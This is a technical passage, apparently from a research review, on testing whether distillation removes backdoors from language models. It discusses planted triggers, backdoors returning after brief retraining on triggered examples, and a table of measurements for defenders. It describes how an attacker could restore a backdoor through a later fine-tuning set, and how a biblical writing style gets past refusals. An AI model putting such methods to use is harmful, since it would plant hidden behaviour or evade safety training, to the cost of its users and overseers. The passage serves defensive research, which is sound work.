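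How well a defence works can also depend on how the attacker labelled the poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues tested existing defences on language models and found that two of them reduced the average ASR to 17.3% and 15.6% for backdoors with changed labels, but left it around 90% when the labels were correct. A third did the opposite, leaving the average at 91.7% with changed labels and 30.6% with correct ones. None of these defences was distillation, but the results are a reason to plant both kinds of backdoor when testing it.

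A useful set of planted backdoors would therefore include a rare trigger, a trigger made of features common in the distillation data, and more than one target behaviour. The defender should also check that each trigger has no effect before planting it. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' tests, the planted trigger was a biblical writing style. Models that had never been trained on this style already answered 72% to 86% of harmful requests written in it, compared with 2% to 23% of the same requests in plain language. The style may get past refusals on its own, or it may activate the unknown backdoor. In either case, the defender could not conclude from a high ASR in the student that the planted backdoor had survived.

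The defender should plant the test backdoor in a copy of the teacher, because if distillation fails to remove it, the student will have a backdoor that it would not otherwise have had. Planting may also disturb the unknown backdoor. It often did in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but in Iwahana and colleagues' main tests the unknown backdoor usually worked about as well as before, or better.

### Backdoors that return after further training

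A low ASR can also mean that the backdoor is inactive but mostly intact. Researchers test for this by briefly training the repaired model on data that include a few triggered examples. A clean model should learn little from so few examples, so if the ASR rises quickly, part of the backdoor was probably still there.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this with image classifiers repaired by five methods. All five had reduced the ASR to very low levels, but the backdoor came back within a few epochs each time. For two of the best methods, the ASR returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training.

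So did classifiers that the researchers had repaired by fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. A real defender can't do this without the trigger, but it shows that a repair can last. To find out why, Min and colleagues examined the models on a straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ(repaired) + λ · θ(backdoored)

The interpolated weights are those of the repaired model at λ = 0 and the backdoored model at λ = 1. The ordinary repairs had not moved the model far enough from the backdoored one along this line, so a little training could return it to weights with a high attack success rate (ASR). The repair with real triggered images had moved it further away. Min and colleagues' method imitates that repair using a reconstructed trigger, and it kept the ASR low after retraining in a range of settings.

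Researchers also brought backdoors back by slightly altering the triggered images, without changing any weights. Their first version of this attack fooled clean classifiers too, so they changed it so that it wouldn't. Without testing on clean classifiers, they could have mistaken an ordinary weakness of image models for a surviving backdoor.

Two other studies support this. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares the activity of the neurons involved in a backdoor before and after a repair. By its measure, the activity stayed very similar across various defences, even though the ASR was low. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After two pruning defences, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. With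 OrthoPurify, the study's own defence, the ASR rose much more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify removed the whole backdoor or only more of it than the pruning defences did.

The retraining data in these experiments contained triggered examples, so the results don't show that a repaired model will regain its backdoor during ordinary use or clean fine-tuning. The practical risk is that an attacker could restore the backdoor by getting a few triggered examples into a later fine-tuning set.

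There appears to be no published test of this kind on a fresh student distilled from a backdoored teacher. The defences in these three studies all changed the suspect model's own weights. A student that starts from random weights should do better, as such students did when Lee, Foote and colleagues measured how quickly models relearned suppressed skills. The outcome is harder to predict for a student that starts from the same pretrained model the attacker fine-tuned. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often have similar weights, so the student's weights may be close to the backdoored teacher's even if it has learned none of the backdoor.

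A defender can run a version of this test with a backdoor they plant themselves. They distil one student from a teacher with the backdoor and another from a teacher without it, then briefly train both on the same few triggered examples. If the first student learns the backdoor faster, distillation passed on part of it, even if both students had a low attack success rate before this training.

### What to measure

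Most of these measurements need a control student distilled from a clean teacher, with the same starting weights, data and settings as the student under test. Defenders rarely have a clean teacher as good as the suspect model, because if they did, they would use it instead. To check ordinary behaviour, they can use the public model from before the suspect fine-tuning as the control's teacher. This control will lack the skills added by fine-tuning, but defenders can use it to check whether the distillation data themselves weaken refusals, as the mathematics problems did in De Muri and colleagues' tests.

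In a test with a planted backdoor, the suspect model can be the clean teacher because it has never learned the planted trigger. The student distilled from it, which the defender hopes to deploy, is also the control. The defender needs only one extra student, distilled from a copy of the suspect model with the planted backdoor, and can delete that student after the test. For the retraining test, the defender should use a copy of the student they want to deploy.

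| Measurement | Teacher | Student | Control student | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR for each planted trigger | Before and after planting | Yes | Yes | The student's ASR is higher than the control's |
| Harmful answers, or predictions per class, without a planted trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | The student's rate is higher than the control's, or one class is far too common |
| Clean accuracy and each required skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | The student scores well below the teacher |
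| Disagreement with the teacher on untrusted inputs | – | Yes | Yes | Disagreements cluster in one class or kind of answer |
| ASR after brief training on a planted trigger | – | Yes | Yes | The student learns the trigger faster than the control |

The number of test inputs limits how small a difference the defender can detect. If two students each answer 10% of 300 harmful requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,000 requests for each student.

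The attack success rate (ASR) can vary between training runs, and testing one student with more requests doesn't reduce that variation. In Dubiński and colleagues' number-list experiment, one of three students trained in the same way had more than twice the ASR of the others, although their different teachers may explain some of the difference. The defender should therefore repeat the planted-backdoor test with several students and look at the highest ASR as well as the average.
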